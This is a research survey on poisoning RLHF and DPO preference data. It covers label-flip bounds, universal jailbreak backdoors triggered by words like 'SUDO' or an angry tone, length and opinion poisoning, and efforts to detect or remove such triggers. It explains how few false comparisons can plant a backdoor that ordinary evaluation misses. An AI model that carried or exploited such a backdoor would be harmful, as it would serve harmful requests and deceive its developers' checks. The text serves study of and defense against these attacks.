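The group also tested whether a corrupted reward model would change the chatbot trained on it. They chose a target answer at random, which the untouched policy picked less than 1% of the time. After RLHF with a poisoned reward model, the policy picked it 93% of the time when 1% of the labels were flipped and 99% when 5% were flipped. They did not report this test at 0.3%, the rate that produced their most striking result.

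### Why some datasets were easier to poison

The language model was so vulnerable partly because of its training data. Wu and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with a fairly limited set of prompts and answers, so identical or nearly identical answers appear in many comparisons. An attacker who flips the comparisons in which copies of the target answer lost removes much of the direct evidence against it. Ninety flips out of 30,000 labels may therefore change a large share of the labels that concern that answer.

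The robot data probably had fewer near-copies. Each example was 30 steps of the robot acting at random, and two such sequences seldom match closely. The attacker therefore had to change how the model scored movement more generally, which meant outweighing many more honest comparisons. This explanation fits the results, but the group did not test it, for example by removing the duplicates from PKU-SafeRLHF and repeating the attack.

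On the Amazon reviews, the attacker also needed twice as many flips to reach 100% against a linear model as against a neural network, although the two were almost equally accurate on new comparisons (91.5% and 92.3%, respectively). The network matched 100% of its training labels, compared with 92.3% for the linear model. This may explain the difference, because a network flexible enough to fit all the original labels can also fit the flipped ones.

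No single way of choosing which labels to flip was always best. The mathematical method did better on the robots, and similarity did better on the reviews when the reward model was a neural network. The two were about equal for promotion in the Atari games. A developer who tested a dataset against only one attack could therefore underestimate the danger.

The 0.3% result deserves some caution. The group ran that experiment only once because training the language model was expensive, while they ran the others five times. The attacker also knew the entire dataset and could flip any label in it. When the group limited the attacker to part of the data in the robot and Atari tests, the attack's success fell fairly slowly, but they did not try this with the language model.

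A real annotator would also be limited to the comparisons they were given. The labels in PKU-SafeRLHF came from only 70 annotators, and the group points out that 4 dishonest ones could poison nearly 6% of the data. A single annotator's share would be about 1.4%, well above 0.3%. But if the developer assigned comparisons at random, that annotator would receive only about one or two of the 90 that matter to the target. A dishonest platform or the publisher of the dataset could reach all 90.

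### What one flip does to training

A successful attack in an experiment doesn't show that fewer flips would have failed, so researchers have turned to simpler models that they can analyse exactly. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study DPO with a log-linear policy. Such a policy describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers, its features ψ, and gives the answer a probability proportional to e^(θ·ψ). Training adjusts only the weights θ.

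Take a comparison with winner w and loser l, and let z be the lead that the policy's implied rewards currently give the winner. The comparison's contribution to the gradient of the loss is

with the honest label: −β · σ(−z) · (ψ(w) − ψ(l))

with the flipped label: +β · σ(z) · (ψ(w) − ψ(l))

Because σ(z) and σ(−z) always add up to 1, subtracting one line from the other gives

change caused by the flip = β · (ψ(w) − ψ(l))

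The change does not depend on the lead z. If the winner is two points ahead, the honest label has a strength of 0.12 in one direction and the flipped label has a strength of 0.88 in the other, so flipping the label makes a total change of 1. If the two answers score equally, both strengths are 0.5 and the total is again 1. A flip therefore changes the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training, and an attacker who knows the features can calculate that change before training starts.

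Training settles where the gradient contributions from all the comparisons sum to zero. Suppose the attacker wants it to settle on a particular target policy. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at that target, which measures how strongly the honest data would push training away from it. The attack succeeds exactly when the flips change the gradient at the target by a total of −g†.

This leads to a minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues scale the features so that each answer's list has a length of at most 1. The difference between two answers is then at most 2 long, and no flip can change the gradient by more than 2β. So

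number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

where ‖g†‖ is the length of g†. If the attacker is content to leave a small remainder ε, the minimum is (‖g†‖ − ε) / (2β).

The thirty comparisons from the earlier example show how this works, if we ignore a small term in the loss that keeps the weights from drifting. Suppose the target policy treats A and B as equal. Each comparison then acts with a strength of 0.5, and A has 24 more votes than B (27 to 3), so the net strength is 12. If β is 0.1 and the features of A and B are as far apart as possible, ‖g†‖ is 12 × 0.1 × 2 = 2.4. Dividing by 2β, or 0.2, gives 12 flips, which is exactly the number that produces a tie.

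If the features of A and B are only 0.5 apart, ‖g†‖ is 0.6 and the lower bound falls to 3 flips, although the attacker still needs 12. The bound can be far too low when the answers are similar, because it assumes that every flip has the largest effect any flip could have.

Yang and colleagues note that a smaller β weakens each flip, so it takes more flips to cancel a given g†. But β also multiplies the contributions of the honest comparisons, so g† tends to shrink along with the flips, and lowering β may not protect a developer much.

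The bound also helps explain why some goals require flipping a fixed share of the data and others only a fixed number of comparisons. The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so if a target conflicts with the whole dataset, doubling the data with the same mix of labels roughly doubles both g† and the number of flips the attacker needs. Nika and colleagues had earlier found the same kind of growth for injection. But if only thirty comparisons conflict with the target, adding thousands on unrelated topics leaves the number of flips needed about the same.

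### Finding the smallest set of flips

Choosing the best set of flips is hard even when the attacker knows the effect of every flip. The attacker has to pick as few vectors as possible from a fixed list, using each at most once, so that they add up to a given total. This is a version of the classic puzzle of finding numbers in a pile that add up to exactly 1,000, say. The problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently.

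The value of each flip to the attacker depends on the other flips. In the simplified analysis of the SpamBayes attack, an extra word never hurt the attacker, but an extra flip can move the policy past the target or to one side of it. Trying every combination soon becomes infeasible, as Xiao and colleagues found with support vector machines.

Yang and colleagues offer two shortcuts. A greedy method picks the comparison whose effect is closest in direction to the change still needed, subtracts that effect from the change, and repeats. A slower method treats the possible combinations of flips as points on a many-dimensional grid and looks for one close to the target, with a penalty for each flip.

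The researchers tested both the grid and greedy methods on Stanford Human Preferences, a public preference dataset. A small language model with fixed weights turned each answer into 768 features. The researchers then picked some comparisons at random, worked out which policy would result from flipping them, and gave the algorithms that policy as the target. With 50 comparisons and 7 planted flips, both methods found all seven, the grid method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy method in 0.00014 seconds.

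After retraining, the attacked policy differed from the clean one by 0.224, measured by adding up the differences in probability. Policies trained on the flips that the algorithms found differed from the intended target by only about 0.012.

These experiments test the search but provide little evidence of how dangerous a few flips are. The target was reachable by design and wasn't chosen for being harmful, and 7 flips out of 50 is a poisoning rate of 14%. The exact choice of flips may not have mattered much. With some settings, the grid method missed many of the planted flips, yet the retrained policy ended up nearly as close to the target. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets, in which different flips can lead to similar policies.

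A larger test used 401 comparisons with 10 planted flips. The greedy method found more of the flips when the researchers selected comparisons that differed from one another than when they drew comparisons at random. Many comparisons in a random sample have similar effects, so the method can easily pick the wrong one.

Similar comparisons still help the attacker, because their effects reinforce one another. Yang and colleagues prove that no attack with K flips can reach the target if

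(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B² · (K + μ · K · (K − 1))

B is the largest effect of any single flip, and μ is the greatest similarity in direction between the effects of any two flips, from 0 for effects at right angles to 1 for effects along the same line. If μ is 0, ten flips together can have at most 3.2 times the effect of the strongest single flip. In the varied sample μ was 0.26, which raises the limit to 5.8 times, and in the random sample it was 0.81, which raises it to 9.1 times. This agrees with the results of Wu and colleagues, who found that the easiest dataset to corrupt was one with many repeated answers.

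A developer can use the formula to rule out some attacks, but only for a specified target. If the condition fails, an attack may or may not exist.

### The same reward model for fewer flips

An attacker who has a working set of flips may be able to get the same result with fewer. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) work out how many fewer. They start with a linear reward model, which multiplies each of an answer's n features by a weight and adds up the results.

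Suppose a dataset contains three comparisons, P, Q and R, and the reward model uses two features. The winner's features minus the loser's are (1, 0) in P, (0, 1) in Q and (1, 1) in R. Flipping P and Q changes the gradient by (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and so does flipping R alone. Both attacks therefore produce the same reward model, but the second needs one flip instead of two.

In a full dataset, let dᵢ be the difference in features for comparison i, and let Δᵢ be the original attack's change to its label. The cheapest equivalent attack makes changes ζᵢ that

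minimise Σ |ζᵢ| while keeping Σ ζᵢdᵢ = Σ Δᵢdᵢ

with every label staying between 0 and 1. There is one equation for each feature and one unknown for each comparison. The more the comparisons outnumber the features, the more freedom the attacker has to look for savings.

Kusaka and colleagues avoid the NP-hard problem by letting a label take any value between 0 and 1. A value of 0.7, for example, could mean that seven out of ten annotators preferred one answer. This makes the task a linear programme, which standard software solves routinely. They then round the labels to values the annotators could really have given, which slightly alters the resulting reward model.

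They also derive a minimum cost. Only part of a set of label changes affects a linear reward model, because some combinations cancel out. If u is the part that has an effect, then

cost ≥ (sum of the squares of u's entries) / (u's largest entry, ignoring its sign)

For the attack that flips P and Q, u is (−1/3, −1/3, −2/3). The squares of its entries sum to 2/3, and its largest entry in absolute value is also 2/3, so the minimum is one flip, and flipping R alone achieves it.

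In simulations with random features, the method reduced the number of flips once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. Kusaka and colleagues then tested it on real language models. They started with RLHFPoison, an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a chatbot's answers longer, and used their method to reduce the number of flips. They then trained each model with DPO on the resulting data.

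| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
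| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The savings rise steadily with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. The method saved nothing on a small dataset with fewer training comparisons than features.

The attack with fewer flips was sometimes less effective, however. On HH-RLHF it had a weaker effect with all three models, and with Phi-3.5-mini it used 30% fewer flips but added only half as much length. Kusaka and colleagues did not report how well the original attack worked with the same reduced number of flips, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving came from the optimisation and how much from accepting a weaker effect.

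HH-RLHF has 160,800 comparisons, so the original attack flipped about 8,000 labels, and the version with the fewest flips still changed about 5,600. Almost every comparison contains some evidence about whether people like longer answers, so an attacker who wants to change that preference has to outweigh much of it. The attacker who wanted to promote one answer in PKU-SafeRLHF needed only about 90 flips.

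### From linear models to large networks

The linear theory is closer to practice than it may seem. A typical reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that turns the network's internal features into a single number. If the developer trained only that layer, the reward would be linear in fixed features and the results would hold exactly. Usually, though, the developer trains the whole network, so the features change during training.

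Yang and colleagues show that in that case a flip still changes the gradient by β times the difference between the gradients of log π(w) and log π(l), but this amount now depends on the network's current weights. An attacker could calculate it at the target and find flips that cancel g† there. Training that reached the target would then have no gradient pushing it away, but it might settle somewhere else first. In classic RLHF, the poisoned reward model's error must also carry through PPO, which the theory doesn't cover.

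Kusaka and colleagues consider the worst case for the developer, in which the network can adapt its features in whatever way suits the attacker. The attacker then has to satisfy one equation instead of one for each feature, so the attack could take far fewer flipped comparisons. The researchers think this case is too pessimistic for real training, since several reward models may fit the poisoned labels equally well and the attacker can't control which one the network learns.

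The experiments suggest that linear models are a useful guide to attacks on neural networks, but a developer who relied on them could overestimate how many flips an attacker needs. Kusaka and colleagues chose their flips as if the features were fixed, then trained every layer of models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the answers still became longer. In the Amazon tests, however, the attack needed only half as many flips against the neural network as against the linear model.

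It is also unclear whether larger networks are harder to corrupt. Gemma-2-2B tolerated about twice as many random swaps as DeBERTa, but the two models differ in design as well as size, and neither test involved a targeted attack.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai used the fixed effect of each flip to build a defence called Trim-K, which leaves out the comparisons whose flips could do the most harm. Their guarantees still apply only to log-linear policies, and their tests on other networks were small and preliminary. So nobody has yet proved, for a large chatbot, a number of flips below which a developer could consider the data safe.

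## Can poisoned comparisons plant a universal jailbreak?

Poisoned comparisons can plant a universal jailbreak backdoor, at least in small open models. Such a backdoor makes a chatbot comply with any harmful request that contains a secret trigger, and Rando and Tramèr were the first to plant one through preference comparisons. About 200 false comparisons were enough to make the reward model favour harmful answers whenever the trigger appeared. The chatbot itself learned the behaviour only when about 2,100 comparisons, or 5% of the data, were false.

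An ordinary jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's safety training, and someone has to find wording that works. With a backdoor, the attacker adds one word, called the trigger, to any request. In most of the experiments the trigger was "SUDO", after the command that lets a user run programs with full control of a Unix computer.

### The experiment

Rando and Tramèr used HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic had published from its own RLHF work. In one part, people chose the more helpful of two answers, and in the other they chose the less harmful one. The attack targeted the harmlessness part, which supplied about 42,500 training comparisons. For each comparison, one annotator had written the prompt and picked the winner, so nobody else had checked the label.

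The annotators had written many of these prompts to provoke bad answers, so that training could discourage such answers. This makes a dishonest annotator's prompts hard to spot, because a developer who searched the data for harmful requests would find thousands written by honest annotators.

To simulate the attack, Rando and Tramèr picked comparisons at random, added the trigger to the end of each prompt and swapped the labels. They wanted a reward model r that behaves as follows, where x is a harmful request and t is the trigger:

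without the trigger: r(x, harmless answer) > r(x, harmful answer)

with the trigger: r(x + t, harmful answer) > r(x + t, harmless answer)

Rando and Tramèr trained Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, starting with supervised tuning on both parts of the dataset. The reward model and PPO stages used only the harmlessness part. The supervised stage also included the poisoned examples, which may have helped the attack, although they report that it works without poisoning that stage.

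For the attack to work, the trigger must also appear in the prompts that the developer uses for PPO. Otherwise the policy would never train on it, and the reward model's hidden preference would have no effect. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer reuses the prompts from the comparisons, as Anthropic had suggested. A developer who collected new prompts for PPO would block this version of the attack unless the attacker could get the trigger into those prompts too.

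### Two hundred comparisons reverse the reward model

Rando and Tramèr tested each reward model on about 2,200 new comparisons, first unchanged and then with the trigger added to every prompt. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored the harmless answer higher.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
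| 0.5% (212 comparisons) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, both reward models already rated the harmful answer higher more than half the time when the trigger was present. A model with 74% accuracy would drop to 26% if all its judgements were reversed. The smaller model's accuracy was 28.2% at 5% poisoning, so the reversal was nearly complete, which is probably why doubling the rate to 10% made so little difference.

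The attack needs few examples because no honest comparison contains the trigger, so the attacker has nothing to outweigh.

Rando and Tramèr tried six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, a row of question marks and a string of random characters, and got similar results. They also tried poisoning only the most harmful conversations, or only those about murder. They describe both attacks as comparable to random poisoning, but their figures for the 7B model are mixed. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the selective attacks were weaker than the random one (accuracy with the trigger was 49.1% and 54.4%, against 42.5%). With 3% poisoned, they were stronger (29.0% and 30.2%, against 38.2%).

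### Why an ordinary test misses it

The reward model's accuracy on comparisons without the trigger stayed at about 74% at every poisoning rate. A developer who tested it on clean comparisons would see nothing wrong, because the model fails only on prompts with the trigger, which nobody but the attacker would write.

Testing on a random slice of the collected data would not help either, even though some of that data would contain the trigger. Suppose the attacker poisons 5% of the collected data. Then about 5% of the labels in the held-out slice are false, and the 7B model agrees with about 72% of them (100% minus 28.2%). It agrees with about 74% of the honest labels, so its overall agreement would be about 74.3%, almost exactly what the developer would expect. The backdoor counts as correct behaviour in such a test because the attacker supplied some of the labels used to score the model.

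### The chatbot is harder to corrupt

Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned 7B reward models to train chatbots of both sizes with PPO. They gave each chatbot 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and a clean reward model scored how harmful the answers were. They removed the trigger before scoring so that it could not affect the scores.

The trigger did not work as a universal jailbreak at a poisoning rate of 4%. It worked at 5% for both model sizes, and the effect was stronger at 10%. At 5% and 10%, the trigger made the chatbots give harmful answers on subjects they had not seen during training, while their average score on prompts without the trigger stayed about the same.

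Two changes lowered the poisoning rate needed for the 7B model to 3%. The first was running PPO over the prompts twice instead of once, although this backdoor was weaker than the one at 5%. The second was poisoning only the most harmful conversations about murder. That backdoor worked well on murder but poorly on other harmful subjects, so it was not really universal. Training the model to be helpful as well as harmless made no difference.

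These results are average scores, so they don't show how often the trigger worked. The chatbots also performed poorly. In the published samples, clean models of both sizes answered some harmful requests with "Sorry, what?", and the models with 10% poisoning sometimes produced only an ellipsis when there was no trigger. Both replies are harmless, so they score well, but a person reading the ellipses might suspect something had gone wrong in training. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training process was brittle and sometimes led to useless text.

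They consider a 5% poisoning rate likely to be impractical for a real attacker, but that depends on how many people label the data. Two average contractors could have supplied 5% of InstructGPT's data. If thousands of people did the labelling, an attacker would need dozens of accomplices or a way to submit labels in other people's names.

### Does RLHF resist poisoning?

Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because honest annotators often disagree, so it already has to cope with noisy labels. Their own results don't fit this explanation very well. The reward model learns from the comparisons, so it should benefit most from any tolerance for noise, yet 212 false labels were enough to reverse its preferences. The attacker's labels also all push in the same direction, unlike random disagreement.

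The resistance seems to come from PPO. The 7B reward model's accuracy with the trigger was nearly the same at 4% poisoning (30.4%) as at 5% (28.2%), but only the second produced a working backdoor. Accuracy shows which answer scores higher, but not by how much, and the size of the gap matters because of PPO's penalty for drifting. The best policy under that penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), so if the starting model is 99 times as likely to refuse as to comply, compliance has to score more than

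β · log 99 ≈ 4.6β

points above refusal before the tuned policy prefers it. A reward model that favours the harmful answer by less than that has a working backdoor, but the chatbot will still mostly refuse. Rando and Tramèr did find that reward models became more confident in their wrong preferences as the poisoning rate rose.

PPO also can't reward a harmful answer until the policy produces one. At 0.5% poisoning, a full pass over the data includes only 212 prompts with the trigger, and the policy may refuse nearly all of them. At 5%, about ten times as many prompts contain the trigger. The experiments don't separate the effect of these extra prompts from that of a more confident reward model.

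The experiments also leave it unclear whether the attacker needs 5% of the data or about 2,100 comparisons, because the dataset was always the same size and the rate and number of false comparisons rose together. Rando and Tramèr infer that the rate matters more, because training the policy for two passes at 3% used more triggered prompts (about 2,550) than one pass at 5% but had a weaker effect. However, the reward model at 3% was weaker too, and the policy may learn less from a repeated prompt than from a new one.

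In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did vary the amount of clean data, although they used supervised tuning instead of RLHF. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They found the same when they tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make them write gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

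If RLHF works the same way, a larger preference dataset would offer little protection, and 2,100 false comparisons might be a small share of a big developer's data. Nobody in these studies tested that. The number of false comparisons needed could instead grow with the dataset if PPO samples prompts at random and stops after a fixed number of steps, because the policy would then train on fewer triggered prompts.

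### Is RLHF needed to make the backdoor universal?

Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models on the poisoned data with supervised tuning alone. Even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the trigger did not unlock harmful answers to new prompts. They concluded that the backdoor generalized because of RLHF. On this view, RLHF makes a backdoor harder to plant but more powerful if it succeeds.

Later work shows that this holds for their data but not in general. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with supervised tuning worked on harmful questions outside the training set. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used only 107 harmful instructions to put backdoors into Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had already trained for safety. About half the instructions had the trigger and a harmful answer, and the rest had the model's original safe answers.

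In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They found that successful backdoors also worked on sets of harmful requests the models had not seen in training. The strongest jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B raised the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 23% to 82%. Models with 4 billion parameters or fewer were much more resistant.

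The later experiments trained the models on a much clearer pattern. They started from models that already refused harmful requests, and the training data showed refusals when the trigger was absent and full compliance when it was present. Rando and Tramèr started from models with no safety training and had to use the answers already in HH-RLHF. Many of those answers are hard to rank, as the clean reward model's 73% accuracy suggests. The attackers in the later studies also wrote the harmful answers themselves, which an annotator who only compares answers can't do.

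Rando and Tramèr point out that a real annotator might do better than their simulated attacker. Their prompts and answers came from Anthropic's earlier models, so they could not choose prompts to suit the model under attack. In a live project, an annotator could look for requests that the current model sometimes answers harmfully, much as the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* looks for prompts that split the model's answers evenly. But the developer might also compare annotators' labels or give some prompts to several people, and the simulation included no such checks.

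### Tests on newer models

*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same trigger on newer models, using PPO as well as DPO, but added it only to violent requests. With PPO and a poisoning rate of 1%, Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B both gave harmful answers to about 62% of violent requests that contained the trigger. At 10%, both figures rose to about 70%.

This looks much worse than the 5% threshold in the original study, partly because the false comparisons all went into violent prompts. The dataset contained about 8,600 of these prompts, and a 1% rate meant about 400 false comparisons, so the attacker controlled close to 5% of the data on violence.

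The trigger also accounts for only part of the 62%. When Dutta and colleagues gave the same two models violent requests with an angry sentence in place of the trigger, 42% and 44% of the answers were still harmful, although neither model had learned to associate anger with harmful answers. The trigger seems to have added about 20 percentage points, unless the anger made the models more compliant. The study's figure for unwanted harm, about 23%, is hard to compare with these because it averages over 200 prompts, only 50 of which were violent requests without a trigger. If most of the harmful answers were to those 50, the models gave harmful answers to most violent requests even without the trigger.

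So the attack works on newer models, but the backdoor may be less selective than the headline figures suggest. Both models are also smaller than those Rando and Tramèr attacked, so we can learn little from these tests about the much larger models companies offer to the public.

Dutta and colleagues were more interested in using an angry tone as the trigger than a fixed word. They poisoned the data with many different angry sentences so that the model would learn to comply when a violent request sounded angry. With PPO and 1% poisoning, angry sentences that had never appeared in training produced harmful answers 57% of the time in Gemma-2B and 66% in Llama-3.2-3B. A user could set off such a backdoor by accident, and a defender would have no single word to look for.

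In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted similar jailbreak backdoors through training that used automatically checked rewards instead of human labels.

### A competition to find the triggers

A developer that can't spot the false comparisons might still find the trigger by examining the finished model. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to do this, held alongside a machine-learning security conference. The organisers trained five 7B Llama 2 chatbots, each with a different trigger, and poisoned 25% of the comparisons to make the backdoors strong. Contestants received the models, a clean set of training comparisons and a clean reward model.

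For each chatbot, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to the end of every question. They couldn't try every combination because each position had about 32,000 possible tokens. The organisers scored each entry by adding up the average rewards for the five chatbots, so a lower total meant more harmful answers.

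The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers. The best of the 12 valid entries reached −33.4, the second −29.7 and the third −20.4. Four teams did about as badly as random strings, or worse.

One contestant found one trigger exactly and another that was missing only the final exclamation mark. Many of the other successful strings looked nothing like the real triggers. In one case, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but produced more harmful answers than it did.

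The two best teams compared the chatbots with one another. All five had started from the same model, so most tokens still had similar internal representations in each. The tokens in a chatbot's trigger had appeared unusually often in its training, so their representations had changed more. For four of the chatbots, this let the winners narrow 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates, which they could search at random. The third team instead repeatedly altered and combined promising strings, but it failed on one of the five chatbots.

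A real defender would rarely have four sibling models with different backdoors. The contestants also knew that each chatbot had a trigger, where it went in the prompt and roughly how long it was. The organisers later told them that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The poisoning rate was five times what the original attack needed. Even so, most teams found no real trigger. The competition shows that a search can succeed under favourable conditions, but it gives little reassurance to someone who has downloaded a single model and doesn't know whether it has a backdoor.

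### What a defender can do without the trigger

The test by Hughes and colleagues is closer to that situation. Their defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three gradient-based search methods never found a planted trigger in a collection of about 800 backdoored models. They found ordinary jailbreak strings instead, which also exist for unpoisoned models.

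A simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17, but the researchers had added it to the list themselves. A defender who didn't know the trigger could reasonably hope to include it if it were a short common word, but not if it were an invented phrase of several words.

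A high rank was also weak evidence when a model was easy to jailbreak. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, half of the ordinary tokens produced harmful answers at least 53% of the time. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating being easy to jailbreak as a warning sign, since a defender can reject a model without knowing the trigger.

Another way to look for a trigger is to have the model generate text without a prompt, since it may have memorised the trigger and could eventually write it out. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor triggered by users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. A fixed trigger word might be easier to recover this way, because the same string appears many times in training.

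Zeng and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor without finding the trigger. They noticed that very different triggers shift a model's internal representation of a request in a fairly consistent direction. They searched for a shift that made the model comply with harmful requests, trained the model to refuse even when that shift was present, and repeated the two steps. On two of the competition's chatbots, this reduced the trigger's success rate from over 95% to under 1% without making the models noticeably less helpful.

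The same defence barely worked against the angry-sentence backdoor. Dutta and colleagues applied it to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the backdoor's success rate fell only from 79.5% to 74.9%. They had planted the backdoor using DPO and thousands of different trigger sentences, so the result doesn't show whether the defence failed because of the varied triggers, the training method or the smaller model.

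## How much of the damage reaches the finished model?

How much of the damage reaches the finished model depends on the training method and on what the attacker wants. In one PPO experiment, training with a reward model that had merely stopped favouring short answers produced a chatbot whose answers were 36% longer. In a DPO experiment, two models learned nearly all the false preferences in their training data, but one showed them in only 30% of its new answers and the other in 7%.

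With PPO, an error in the reward model has no effect until the policy generates an answer whose reward it inflates. Training then makes such answers more common. With DPO, the policy trains on the stored comparisons and generates no answers during training.

### Longer answers under PPO

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a chatbot's answers longer without making them less safe. Companies often charge by the length of the text, so longer answers cost users more. The attacker can only flip labels, and chooses which ones to flip with a method called RankPoison.

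RankPoison starts with the comparisons in which the shorter answer won. Among these, it keeps the ones that a clean reward model considers close, meaning those with a small value of

|r(winner) − r(loser)|

Flipping a comparison that was nearly a tie should do little harm to what the reward model learns about safety. The attacker then flips the comparisons whose two responses differ most in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

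Wang and colleagues tested this on Meta's LLaMA-7B and a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 330,000 comparisons. As a baseline, they flipped 5% of the labels, chosen at random from the comparisons where the shorter answer had won. These flips also favour longer answers, so the baseline is stronger than flipping labels entirely at random.

| | No attack | Random choice | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
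| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Reward model scores the safer answer higher | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Average length of the chatbot's answers, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Answers longer than the clean chatbot's | – | 57% | 73% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The clean reward model gave slightly higher scores to shorter answers, and the one poisoned with RankPoison showed no clear link between length and score. After PPO training, this modest change led to much longer answers, perhaps because PPO can exploit even a small gain in score.

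The reward model's accuracy was also a poor guide to the chatbot's safety. The randomly chosen flips barely changed its accuracy on safety, but the chatbot trained with it gave harmful answers nearly twice as often. A developer who tested only the reward model would have missed this increase. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain the mismatch.

Leaving out the filter for close calls made the attack stronger and easier to notice. The average answer grew to 116 tokens, and 16.7% of answers were harmful. At a poisoning rate of 1%, RankPoison had no clear advantage over random selection.

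Wang and colleagues also used the method to make a chatbot sound excited, and exclamation marks appeared in 76% of its answers, up from 1.7%. When they tried to lengthen only the answers to questions containing "How", other answers grew longer too. The average length rose from 65 to 81 tokens for "How" questions and from 62 to 71 for other questions.

### Picking the best of 32 answers

Best-of-N is a simpler alternative to PPO. The policy generates N answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring answer. The developer can then repeat the process with the improved policy.

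*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used 32 answers per prompt and three rounds. The attacker adds comparisons to a public dataset to make a chatbot praise or criticise a target, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees. A language model rewrote good answers to include the praise or criticism. In most of the added comparisons, the rewritten answer was marked as better than either a poor answer or one that expressed the opposite opinion.

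The attacker added 2,000 poisoned comparisons to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, an increase of 4.6%, and 3,500 to Stanford Human Preferences, an increase of 1%. The reward models remained about 72% accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when the attacker wanted praise, the reward models trained on the poisoned HH-RLHF data scored the planted answer above the original winner 95% of the time, compared with 30% for a reward model trained on clean data.

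Baumgärtner and colleagues ran 24 attacks, one for each combination of six targets, two opinions and two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the planted opinion became more common over the three rounds and ended up in at least 10% of the selected answers. By that standard, 18 succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attacks that planted praise, the praise appeared in response to at least 95% of the test prompts, whatever their subject, which any user would notice. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five attacks it appeared at most 3% of the time.

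Repeated selection can amplify a rare behaviour very quickly. If the policy includes the planted opinion in a share q of its answers, the chance that at least one of 32 answers contains it is

1 − (1 − q)^32

A reward model that always picked the planted opinion could raise that opinion's share in a single round from 0.1% to 3%, from 1% to 28%, or from 5.3% to about 82%. Real reward models are less consistent, but one round at least doubled the share in most of the experiments.

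In the experiments, the attack always succeeded when the policy expressed the planted opinion more than 5.3% of the time before the first selection. A clean policy would rarely praise Pfizer unprompted. In these experiments, though, the developer also used the winning answers from the poisoned dataset for supervised tuning, so the policy had already learned to imitate the planted answers.

*Best-of-Venom* therefore measures an attack on two stages of training at once. Baumgärtner and colleagues think an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably fail unless the policy already mentioned the target often. Poisoning the supervised stage alone may not be enough either. When they used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned policy's answers, it rarely picked ones that mentioned the target until most of the answers did.

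### 212 chosen comparisons under DPO

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that planting a backdoor requires poisoning only 0.5% of the data under DPO, compared with at least 4% under PPO. The experiments used the same 42,500 harmlessness comparisons and the same kind of backdoor as Rando and Tramèr.

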